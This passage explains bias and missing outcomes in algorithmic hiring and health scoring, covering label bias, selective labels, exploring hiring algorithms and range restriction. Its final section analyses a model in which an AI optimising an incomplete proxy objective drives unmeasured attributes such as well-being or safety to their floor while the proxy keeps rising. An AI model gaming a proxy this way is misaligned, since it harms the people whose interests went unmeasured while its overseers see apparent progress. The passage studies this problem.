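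New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, about the algorithm in 2019, according to a news item in the AI Incident Database. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* reports later findings of the same problem in other settings and describes it as far more common than unrepresentative training data. One example is emergency triage, where the standard method relies partly on how many resources a patient is expected to use. At one medical centre, the researchers asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss. They found that the method caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

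Other researchers have looked for ways to find a bad label sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on the same hospital problem and reports that it could identify the least biased of the three labels from 1,024 records, about 3% of the data. The tool chooses among labels that the team supplies, so it can select a measure of health only if the team has included one.

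*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check because it is a reliable, well-measured record of the care people use. That is probably true of a check on all patients together, since sicker people generally cost more. Comparing cost with illness separately for each race would have revealed the problem, and Obermeyer's team did essentially that.

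### What employers lack

The hospital had health measures for patients with both high and low scores, so the researchers could compare the label with something closer to the target. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* acknowledges that these measures are also flawed, because people who never see a doctor get neither a diagnosis nor a blood pressure reading, so it recommends using several measures. But a laboratory result does not depend on how much an insurer spent on the patient, and it is much less biased than cost.

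An employer rarely has anything comparable. It has no performance records for the applicants it rejected, and the ratings of those it hired usually come from the managers whose fairness is in doubt. Obermeyer and colleagues list hiring among other fields where labels carry racial and gender biases.

Sometimes an employer can measure a requirement directly. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system's minimum height and weight for guards, which excluded many women. The prison system wanted strong guards and could have tested their strength. But a strength test measures only one requirement of the job, and an employer still has to judge the rest.

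Statistical corrections are limited by the same lack of data. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) corrects a biased measure using others that the bias does not affect. In one test, on data from a job-training experiment, it adds a known bias to the recorded outcome and relies on earlier earnings, which the added bias does not change. To use this method, an employer would need a record of performance that it knew was free of its managers' prejudices. Other methods correct the labels directly, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that they rely on simplifying assumptions. An employer that knew its managers marked foreign graduates down by 0.4 points could add 0.4 to those graduates' ratings, but the ratings alone do not show whether a gap of 0.4 comes from prejudice or a real difference in the work.

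### An experiment with a known bias

Researchers can work without the missing target by adding a known bias to real records and measuring how much of it a model learns. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, did this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as correct and used them as Y*. To make the biased label, Y, they drew a random amount for each applicant, averaging b points, then added it to men's scores and subtracted it from women's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5.

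The model received each application as an embedding, a list of about a thousand numbers that represents the content. A commercial program produced the embedding from the person's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts. The researchers left out any field for gender, but a second model could still predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. AUC here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the correct order, so guessing would score 50%.

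The researchers measured the bias in the model's predictions with a method borrowed from discrimination studies in which employers receive applications that are identical except for the name. They used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and memberships such as fraternities. The bias is the average predicted score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

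A short derivation shows how much of the added bias a model should inherit. Write r for the embedding and π(r) for the probability that an applicant with that embedding is a man. A model that predicts the biased label perfectly outputs

E[Y | r] = E[Y* | r] + E[B | r]

The added error depends only on gender and averages b for men and −b for women, so

E[B | r] = b × π(r) − b × (1 − π(r)) = 2b × π(r) − b

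When we subtract the prediction for the female version from that for the male version, the final −b cancels, which leaves

bias of the model = bias with correct labels + 2b × [average π for male versions − average π for female versions]

The term in square brackets was estimated at 0.91, meaning that rewriting an application from female to male raised the predicted probability that the applicant was male by an average of 91 percentage points. The estimated bias with correct labels was −0.64 ± 0.56. With b = 1, the model's bias is therefore about −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in favour of men. The model learns 1.82 of the 2 points that separate the two groups' labels, and its total bias is lower than 1.82 only because the estimated bias with correct labels is against men.

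The researchers' trained models closely followed this formula. As b increased, fewer women were among the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, and at b = 2.5 there were almost none. The average true score of the selected group also fell, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women.

At b = 0.35 the formula's two terms cancel, since 2 × 0.35 × 0.91 is about 0.64. A model trained on labels that favour men by 0.7 points would then appear unbiased in an audit that used this test.

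### Taking gender out of the inputs

If the embeddings contained no information about gender, the term in square brackets would be zero and the model would inherit none of this bias. Isley and colleagues examined three common ways to reduce the gender information in embeddings.

Redaction replaces names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender with neutral terms. The male and female versions of an application become identical, so the measured bias must be zero. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted text with an AUC of 81.3%, because men's and women's applications also differed in subtler ways. A model trained on biased scores can use these differences to favour men. An employer that tests its hiring model only by swapping the names on applications could miss this bias.

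Orthogonalisation adjusts the embeddings to remove their statistical connection with gender. If it succeeds completely, women's share of those selected equals their share of the applicants, even if the women are better qualified on average. In the experiment, it left a moderate bias and selected people with lower true scores than the researchers' own method did.

Marginalisation makes two predictions for each applicant, one from the male version and one from the female version, and averages them. This also guarantees a measured bias of zero. But with correct labels, the model had given female versions 0.64 points more, apparently to make up for strengths that were more common among women and that the embeddings didn't capture. Averaging removed this advantage, so marginalisation selected substantially fewer women, and a weaker group overall, than the researchers' method.

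For their own approach, they worked with the admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 features that ought to count, such as grades in particular subjects and the strength of each referee's endorsement. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to extract these features from the applications. Gender was much harder to predict from the rubric features, with an AUC of 61.7%. Models trained on them had almost no measured bias at any value of b, and the groups they selected were the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores.

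The rubric models came closer than the embedding models to the stipulated true scores, but they were worse at predicting the biased scores they had trained on. A team that chose between them by testing on the biased scores would have wrongly picked the embedding models.

The result probably overstates how well the rubric works, because the researchers based it on the officers' scoring guide and revised it when preliminary models disagreed sharply with the officers. The rubric was therefore likely to fit the same officers' scores. The researchers also used first-year grades in quantitative courses as the target, and the rubric models again selected better students. Grades are a more independent measure, but they exist only for people who enrolled.

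A rubric gives less protection when the bias concerns something in the rubric. In another test, the researchers raised the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still showed almost no gender bias when the researchers swapped male and female versions. But they selected weaker applicants as the added advantage grew, and eventually weaker ones than the embedding models selected. The rubric included each applicant's field of study, so the models learned to give it too much weight. An employer's rubric might include unbroken employment, and a model could learn from recruiters to overvalue it, which would disadvantage people who had taken time off to raise children.

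### When dropping a feature helps

The rubric works partly by discarding information, which would normally make predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when it makes them better. Let Z be a feature that the team could drop and X all the others. Let D be the amount by which adding Z changes the forecast for a person. Among people with the same X, these changes average zero. If we expand the squared errors, measured against the target, most terms cancel and we get

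error with Z − error without Z = E[D²] − 2 × E[D × Y*]

The term E[D²] is exactly how much Z reduces the error on the label. On the target, the same term adds to the error, and Z offsets this only if it tends to raise forecasts for people with a high Y* and lower them for the rest. For a model whose forecast changes in proportion to Z, the researchers derive a simple sufficient condition for dropping Z. The condition holds when, among people who are alike in every other feature, Z is correlated with the label in one direction and with the target in the other.

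Suppose half of a group of otherwise identical applicants mention a rowing club. Recruiters hired 70% of the rowers and 40% of the others, but 50% of the rowers and 55% of the others should have been hired. A model trained on the hiring decisions that uses this feature predicts 0.70 for the rowers and 0.40 for the others, which are off by 0.20 and 0.15. A model trained without the feature predicts 0.55 for everyone, which is off by 0.05 for the rowers and correct for the others.

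A feature can make predictions worse even when the labels favor the right group. The formula shows that including a yes-or-no feature like this one helps only if the real difference between the groups is more than half the difference in the labels. Even if rowers were slightly better hires, by 58% to 52%, the team should still drop the feature, because recruiters exaggerated a 6-point difference into a 30-point one.

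In criminal justice, the same feature can predict more arrests but less offending. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But a model trained on arrests gives them a higher risk score, because the police are more likely to arrest them again.

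Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on a synthetic version of Obermeyer's hospital data, created to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

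This qualifies the advice in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which says that an algorithm with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs, and tells teams to focus on the target. A better label is still the more direct remedy, but when none exists, choosing the inputs carefully can reduce the harm.

An employer can calculate how rowing is related to past hiring decisions, but not to Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample or, failing that, testing a range of plausible assumptions about it. The employer has to consider why recruiters liked rowers and whether rowing is relevant to the job. Dropping every doubtful feature can make predictions worse, because if the errors in the labels are purely random, extra information generally improves predictions of the target too.

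### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon abandoned an internal hiring algorithm that marked down résumés containing terms such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". People usually attribute this to label bias, saying that the company's past hiring decisions favoured men and the algorithm learned to do the same. Isley and colleagues point out that missing information could have had the same effect, even with correct labels.

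Suppose that an employer should hire 60% of applicants with strong code samples and 20% of those without, and that its past decisions were all correct. The model cannot read code samples. If a quarter of the applicants with "women's" on their résumés have strong samples, and half of the other applicants do, the correct hiring rates are 30% and 40%. The model learns to lower an applicant's predicted chance of being hired by ten percentage points for the word. Now suppose that the samples are equally good in both groups and the correct rate is 40% for each, but that prejudiced recruiters hired only 30% of the applicants with "women's" on their résumés. The model learns the same penalty from these decisions, and in both cases it applies the penalty even to a woman with excellent code samples.

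Giving the model the code samples removes the penalty if the cause is missing information, but if the cause is prejudice, the penalty remains until the employer changes the labels or removes the word and anything else that reveals the applicant's gender.

The admissions experiment contains a real example of the first kind. A bias of 0.64 points against men appeared with the officers' original scores, before the researchers had added any bias, and it almost vanished when they gave the model a fuller set of features. They concluded that the embeddings had missed something relevant and that the officers' scores were probably fair. Amazon could have run a similar test by adding more job-related information to its model. If the penalty had disappeared, missing information would have been the likely cause, but a penalty that remained could have come from either prejudice or some relevant quality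 that nobody had recorded.

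## The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, hires 200 people, and finds a year later that 150 of them have succeeded in the job, a success rate of 75%. If the employer had hired everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 15% (if all 800 rejected applicants had failed) to 95% (if they had all succeeded), and the employer's records don't narrow that range.

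This is the problem of selective labels, which got its name from a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and others. It would remain even if the employer's records of its staff were free of label bias. Let Y be 1 for success in the job and 0 for failure, and let Z be 1 for a person hired and 0 for a person rejected. The success rate among all applicants then lies between

P(Y = 1 and Z = 1) and P(Y = 1 and Z = 1) + P(Z = 0)

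so the width of the range is the share of applicants whom the employer rejects, here 80 percentage points. A hundred times as many applications, handled in the same way, would leave the range just as wide.

### Learning only from the people hired

Most hiring models learn from people who were hired and then score applicants. The scores mislead when recruiters used information that is missing from the file. Suppose recruiters phone every applicant but keep no notes. Of 100 applicants without a degree, they hire the 20 who impress them on the phone, and 16 of those succeed. Of the 80 they reject, 24 would have succeeded. They also hire all 100 applicants with a degree, of whom 65 succeed.

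The true success rates are 40% without a degree and 65% with one. In the file, however, they are 80% and 65%, so the model ranks people without degrees first. If the employer then drops the phone calls to save time, the model's ranking will favor the group that succeeds less often. Testing the model on employees held out of training would not reveal the mistake, because the employer selected them using the same phone calls.

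For applicants with the same file, x, the error is

E[Y | x] − E[Y | x, hired] = P(rejected | x) × (E[Y | x, rejected] − E[Y | x, hired])

For the applicants without degrees, this is 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.4, so the model overrates them by 40 percentage points. If recruiters had learned nothing useful from the phone calls, the difference in parentheses would be zero and the model would be right. If recruiters had chosen charming people who then did worse than average, the model would underrate the group.

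Some developers avoid the gap by giving every applicant a label. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes two ways to do this, which are to predict the recruiter's decision or to record every rejected applicant as a failure. Both treat the recruiter's decision as always correct. In the example, the second method would give applicants without degrees a success rate of 16%, when the true rate is 40%. Li and colleagues also cite research finding that these approaches tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

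### Reweighting by the chance of selection

A better approach is to let each person hired stand in for similar people whom the employer rejected. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants have experience and 400 do not. Recruiters hire 180 of the experienced applicants, of whom 140 succeed, and 20 of the inexperienced ones, of whom 10 succeed. An experienced applicant had a 30% chance of getting the job, so each one hired counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.3 people. An inexperienced applicant had a 5% chance, so each one hired counts as 20. The estimated number of successes is 140/0.3 + 10/0.05, or about 667, which is 67% of all applicants.

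Reweighting depends on two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call missing at random, is that among people whose files look the same, those hired are no better or worse than those rejected. The phone calls violate this assumption, and reweighting would just repeat the figure of 80% for people without degrees. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of applicant had some chance of getting the job. Reweighting cannot estimate outcomes for a kind of applicant that recruiters always reject, and the estimate is unstable when the chance of being hired is very small. For example, one more success among the 20 inexperienced recruits would raise the overall estimate by two points.

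Adding detail to the file makes the assumption that recruiters knew nothing else of importance more plausible, but it makes the other assumption less plausible, because fewer of the people hired will resemble any given rejected applicant.

### Lenient and strict screeners

Differences between recruiters can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two recruiters. The strict one hires 100 people, of whom 80 succeed, and the lenient one hires 200, of whom 150 succeed. If the lenient recruiter would hire everyone the strict one would, the 100 extra hires account for the 70 extra successes. About 70% of the borderline applicants, whom only the lenient recruiter would hire, therefore succeed, even though the strict recruiter has no outcomes for them.

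The employer can test a model in a similar way, using only outcomes it already has. It takes the lenient recruiter's 200 hires and removes the 100 with the lowest model scores. If more than 80 of the remaining 100 succeeded, the model and the lenient recruiter together did better than the strict recruiter at the same hiring rate.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this method, which they call contraction, to bail decisions in New York City. Of the 758,027 defendants in their data, judges released 73.6% before trial. Only those released could miss a court date, which was the outcome the algorithm predicted. The researchers compared judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, because cases were assigned among them almost at random.

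The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the additional defendants jailed had been the ones the algorithm rated riskiest among the lenient judges' releases, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1%.

The comparison would make the algorithm look better than it is if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risky defendants from information missing from the file, such as how defendants behaved in court. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on defendants released by lenient judges and applied it to those released by stricter judges. Its predictions matched the actual rates, which suggests that the lenient judges had no such advantage.

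Contraction can only remove people from the group that a lenient decision-maker accepted. To test a policy that would also release people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants who had been released. They estimated that the policy would lead to 24.7% fewer missed court dates at the same release rate. In their example of how this method could go wrong, judges jail everyone with a gang tattoo, the file does not record tattoos, and the method assigns tattooed defendants the lower risk of people without them. The researchers repeated the estimate on the assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The policy still achieved 58.3% of its estimated gain, because most of the gain came from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and their outcomes were on record.

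Hiring is a harder case because employers reject most applicants, while the judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants. Even a lenient recruiter turns down most people, and contraction provides no evidence about applicants whom no recruiter would accept.

### Ranges in place of single estimates

An employer that trusts none of these assumptions can still report a range. A range of 15% to 95% is too wide to be of much use, but the employer may only need to know which of two models picks more people who succeed. Suppose an old model and a new one each pick 200 of the 1,000 past applicants, and they agree on 170. Those 170 add the same number of successes to both models, whatever their missing outcomes are, so the employer only has to compare the other 30 picks from each. Recruiters had hired all 30 of the people whom only the old model picks, and 10 succeeded. They had hired 18 of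 the 30 whom only the new model picks, and 15 succeeded. The other 12 have no outcomes, so the new model's 30 contain between 15 and 27 successes, which is more than the old model's 10 even if all 12 would have failed.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this kind of reasoning to fairness. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and fairness by the difference between the groups' selection rates. They make no assumption about how the earlier decision-makers chose people. They test whether any way of filling in the missing outcomes would make it impossible to improve the current algorithm on one of these measures without making another worse. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing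 outcomes are.

This could matter in court, because US law can forbid a hiring test that excludes more of one group if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. If the labels are missing at random and there is overlap, the method reweights the data to give a single answer. The researchers are still preparing applications to real data.

A randomised trial, in which some recruiters see a model's advice and others do not, would make such comparisons easier. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a December 2025 commentary on a method for analysing these trials, sets out two conditions. The first is that a person's outcome may depend on the decision about them but not on how anyone reached it. The second is that the outcome must not depend on decisions about other people, which is doubtful in hiring because new colleagues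 affect one another's work.

The surest way to narrow a range is to collect more outcomes. Suppose the employer in the opening example also hires 50 of the 800 rejected applicants, chosen at random, and 20 of them succeed. The estimated success rate among all applicants is then (150 + 0.4 × 800)/1,000, or 47%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 58%. This estimate needs no assumption about what the recruiters knew. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives a method for deciding where to spend money on such outcomes. It calculates the possible range for the average loss in the worst cases, which for an employer might be its costliest 5% of hires, and ranks groups by how much uncertainty their outcomes would remove per unit of cost.

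But in the example the employer hired 30 people who failed, which is what it wanted a model to avoid. It could reduce the cost by choosing more carefully whom to try, and by trying them at an earlier, cheaper stage, such as the interview.

### An algorithm that explores

Choosing whom to try matters more once a model replaces the recruiters, because the model's choices determine which labels the employer will have next year. A model that gives theatre graduates low scores because of three bad interviews may never select another one, so there would be no new data to show that the scores were wrong. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a 2026 conference paper that gives hiring as an example, shows mathematically that simple fixes do not guarantee fairness over time in this situation.

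Li and colleagues tested an algorithm designed to seek out unfamiliar applicants. Their data cover 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on the basis of an online form, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The label, which exists only for interviewed applicants, is 1 if the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. If the company had interviewed everyone, the share of applicants with a label of 1 could therefore have been anything from about 0.6% to 95%.

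The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. Both start from the same logistic regression, trained on the 2,617 people whom the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Given one interviewee who joined the company and one who did not, it ranked them correctly 64% of the time. Each algorithm then works through the 39,947 later applications in rounds of 100:

1. It gives every applicant in the round a score.
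2. It selects those with the highest scores, choosing as many people each month as the recruiters actually interviewed.
3. It adds the interview results of the people it selected to its training data.
4. It retrains the regression and moves on to the next round.

The algorithms differ only in the score. The supervised algorithm uses the predicted chance of a hire. The exploring algorithm, known as an upper confidence bound or UCB algorithm, adds a bonus:

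score(x) = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of the applicant's features, x̄ is the average of these lists in the training data, and V measures how much the features vary, summed over everyone in that data. The bonus is large for people unlike those in the data. The total is an optimistic estimate of the person's chances, near the top of a 95% confidence interval.

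Suppose the only feature is whether someone studied theatre, and 20 of the 1,000 people in the training data did. A theatre graduate gets a bonus of 0.43 and anyone else gets less than 0.01. If 200 of the 1,000 had studied theatre, the bonus for theatre graduates would be 0.12. As the bonus shrinks, the algorithm's prediction counts for more, and if theatre graduates have done badly in interviews, the algorithm will stop choosing them.

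Because the researchers worked from past records, step 3 was incomplete. An algorithm could learn about the people it selected only if recruiters had interviewed them too. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. Li and colleagues point out that if recruiters had picked the best five using information that wasn't in the file, the algorithm would become too optimistic about the rest.

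| Who selects | Black or Hispanic people among those selected | Women among those selected | Hires per 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10 |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32 (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27 (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of all applicants. The supervised algorithm cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it, although its score includes no term for diversity. The bonus applies to every feature in the data, including education, work history, race, ethnicity and gender. When the researchers removed the last three, Black and Hispanic people's share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. The estimated hiring rate also fell slightly.

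Li and colleagues also tried a supervised algorithm with a quota that matched each group's share of the applicant pool. Its estimated hiring rate was only about 10%. They think this is because applications arrive continuously, so a quota makes the algorithm select from a group in weeks when that group's applicants are weak and turn away good applicants from it in other weeks.

The exploring algorithm does not guarantee diversity either. In a simulation where Black applicants became steadily stronger, it detected the change sooner than the supervised algorithm did. In simulations where a minority group's applicants became weaker, it selected far fewer of them. The researchers saw no sign that either algorithm was learning in the real data, which cover only 16 months of selection, so the evidence for the long-term benefits of exploring comes from theory and these simulations.

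### Three estimates of the hiring rate

The demographic shares in the table are exact because the file records demographics for all applicants. The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates because both algorithms selected many people whom the company never interviewed. Li and colleagues handled these missing outcomes in three ways.

They first looked only at applicants who had been interviewed. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters' choices, then ranked the interviewees by this model and by each algorithm. Interviewees whom the imitation model scored higher were no more likely to be hired. Among those whom only the supervised algorithm placed in the top half, 16.7% joined the company, compared with 7.5% of those whom only the imitation model placed there. The figures for the exploring algorithm were similar, at 16.6% and 6.3%. This comparison has no missing outcomes, but it excludes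 applicants who were not interviewed, and recruiters might still have been good at screening out the hopeless ones.

The second method, reweighting, produced the 32% and 27% in the table. The assumption that labels are missing at random is more plausible here than in most hiring, because recruiters saw little beyond the information in the file. They did see some details that the researchers had simplified, such as the name of a university. The researchers tested the assumption using the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters. If recruiters had used valuable hidden information, applicants approved by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those approved by lenient ones, but they did no better. The researchers also found that everyone the algorithms selected had some estimated chance of an interview.

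The third method used the same random assignment to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter read their form. Among these people, the estimated hiring rate was 8.5% for those with high scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% for those with low scores. For the supervised algorithm, the rates were 8.5% and 5.6%. These differences are in the same direction as the other results, but each is only about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily explain them. They are much smaller than the difference between 10% and 27% or 32%, so a company that used the algorithms only for borderline cases should expect a smaller improvement.

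Together, the three methods give good evidence that this company's recruiters were choosing badly by its own standard. The exact estimate of the improvement depends mostly on the reweighting.

### Being hired as a measure of quality

Li and colleagues define an applicant's quality as the chance that the company would hire the person after an interview, which is itself a proxy. That chance depends on the preferences of the interviewers, who graded "cultural fit" among other things, and on the applicant's willingness to accept an offer. The researchers acknowledge that managers' judgments may be biased, and present their results as a test of whether algorithms can improve the company's decisions by its own criteria. Exploration provides labels for applicants who would otherwise have none, but if interviewers undervalue a group, the algorithm will learn from the new interviews to undervalue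 it too.

The researchers could make only a limited check against performance at work. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period, 296 had performance ratings. The check on top ratings used 180 employees, and the check on promotions used 233. Since 13% of employees got the top rating and 8% were promoted, each result depends on about 20 people who succeeded.

The imitation model gave high scores to employees who resembled the recruiters' usual choices, and those employees were less likely to get a top rating. The supervised algorithm's scores had a weak positive relationship with both top ratings and promotion, which could be due to chance. The exploring algorithm's scores predicted promotion but had no clear relationship with ratings. These results don't support the idea that recruiters were passing over likely hires to find better workers, but they are only weak evidence that the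 algorithms would find better workers.

Selection could also explain part of the recruiters' poor result. People hired despite a weak form probably excelled in the interviews, while people with a strong form could get in with a less impressive interview. A good form might then look useless or even harmful among employees, although it was informative among applicants.

### Range restriction

Personnel psychologists faced missing outcomes as well as the criterion problem. They measure a selection test's validity by correlating scores with later job performance, but they have performance data only for the people who were hired. If an employer hires only high scorers, its staff differ little in score, so the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction.

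The standard correction uses the ratio u, which is the standard deviation of scores among employees divided by that among applicants. If the employer selected people directly on the test and the correlation among employees is r, the estimate for applicants is

r / √[u² + r²(1 − u²)]

With r = 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.46 if u = 0.6 but only 0.33 if u = 0.9. A test can therefore look much more or less useful depending on u, and many published studies do not report the applicants' scores needed to calculate u.

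Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that earlier summaries of this research had systematically corrected too much. Their argument concerns concurrent studies, in which researchers give a test to existing staff. These people got their jobs through something else, such as an interview, so selection narrowed the range of their test scores only to the extent that the test and the interview agree. If ρ is the correlation between the two among applicants, a standard formula gives

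u² for the test = 1 − ρ² × (1 − u² for the interview)

Suppose selection cut the spread of interview scores to 60% of its original size, and the correlation ρ between interview and test scores is 0.5. The spread of test scores falls only to about 92%, so a correction based on 60% would be far too large.

Sackett and colleagues concluded that selection procedures remain useful but that their relationships with job performance are "considerably lower than previously thought". According to SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, the revised figures suggest that structured interviews may be the best predictor, rather than the cognitive ability tests that psychologists had long ranked first. Sackett and colleagues recommended making no correction for concurrent studies without a credible value of u.

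The revision drew several critical replies. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, a 2023 commentary by Oh, Mendoza and Le, identifies three propositions behind the revision: that selection in concurrent studies is always indirect, that the real basis of selection is rarely highly correlated with the test, and that indirect selection therefore narrows scores very little in realistic conditions. The third proposition depends largely on the second. If ρ were 0.8 in the example above, the spread of test scores would fall to 77%.

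*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* objects that employers' hiring decisions are only one form of selection. Employers also dismiss weak staff after a trial period and promote strong ones out of the job, and some of the best candidates decline their offers. All of this can narrow the range further at both ends, and the classical formulas do not account for all of it. Another critic complained that the revised estimates did not control for job complexity. Sackett's team replied that it supports correction whenever the necessary information about applicants exists, but objects to guessing when it is missing.

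Making no correction amounts to assuming that u is 1, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but a large correction without evidence can make a mediocre test look good. When u is unknown, it would be more honest to report a range, such as 0.30 to 0.46 in the example above. An employer can avoid much of the dispute by keeping every applicant's test score, because it can then calculate u without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. The correction would still assume that the relationship between scores and performance is the same at low scores, where the employer may never have hired anyone.

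## Goals with many parts and objectives that omit some

An objective can fail even when every record behind it is correct. An employer that cares about output, retention and help to colleagues might measure output perfectly, optimize for it alone, and end up with lower retention and less help to colleagues. How large these losses are depends on what the system optimizing the objective can change.

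### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who can improve the world only through a robot. The paper represents the state of the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …), one for each attribute the person cares about. The person's utility, U(s), increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. This constraint represents limited resources such as time or money. Once they run out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

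The person gives the robot a proxy objective, Ũ, that includes J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. Ũ increases with each attribute it includes and ignores the rest. The robot changes the world step by step, pushing Ũ as high as it will go. The first theorem is that if the world settles at a final state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k

To see why, suppose the robot stopped while an omitted attribute was still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the robot could use to increase an attribute the objective includes. The new state would be feasible and have a higher Ũ, so the robot would not have finished optimizing. This holds for any search method and any gain, however small.

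Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, that the objective is revenue plus engagement, and that the site starts at (2, 2, 6, 6). The table shows one route the system could take.

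| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system first uses up spare resources, since the starting squares total only 80. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, which also raises utility until it reaches its maximum of 20. After that, each gain in the proxy lowers utility. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86. Designers who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

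An incomplete objective can still leave the designers better off. The final utility is 10 with one attribute in the objective, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. An objective that omits only one attribute therefore improves on the starting utility of 16, and a site that began at (1, 1, 1, 1) would gain even from an objective with a single attribute.

### When the loss has no limit

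In this example the floor at zero limits the damage. The second theorem identifies when lower floors allow losses of any size. Call optimisation u-costly if pushing the proxy to its highest value eventually leaves utility at u or below. The theorem is that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- For every u, every continuous, increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

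Compact here means closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. The second statement follows from the first. Because the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value. If the floor is low enough, the robot can lower an omitted attribute from that state and use the resources to raise the proxy further. The new state must have utility below u, because no state with utility of at least u has a higher proxy value than the old one.

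Suppose a company divides a technician's 40 hours between repairs, which it counts, and safety checks, which it does not. Let utility be ln(repair hours) + ln(checking hours), so that each extra hour on a task is worth less than the one before. Utility is 5.99 with an even split, 3.66 with one hour of checks, and −0.92 with 36 seconds of checks. It falls without limit as checks approach zero, but a law requiring one hour of checks would keep it from falling below 3.66. If every hour on either task were worth the same, utility would depend only on the total hours, and moving time from checks to repairs would not lower it.

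The website example is not strictly a case of unlimited loss, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as one. Resource use in the example depends on the square of each attribute, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Real attributes usually have floors too, so the first theorem probably applies more widely than the second. The second is a warning about omitted attributes, such as safety, that can get so bad that no gain elsewhere makes up for it.

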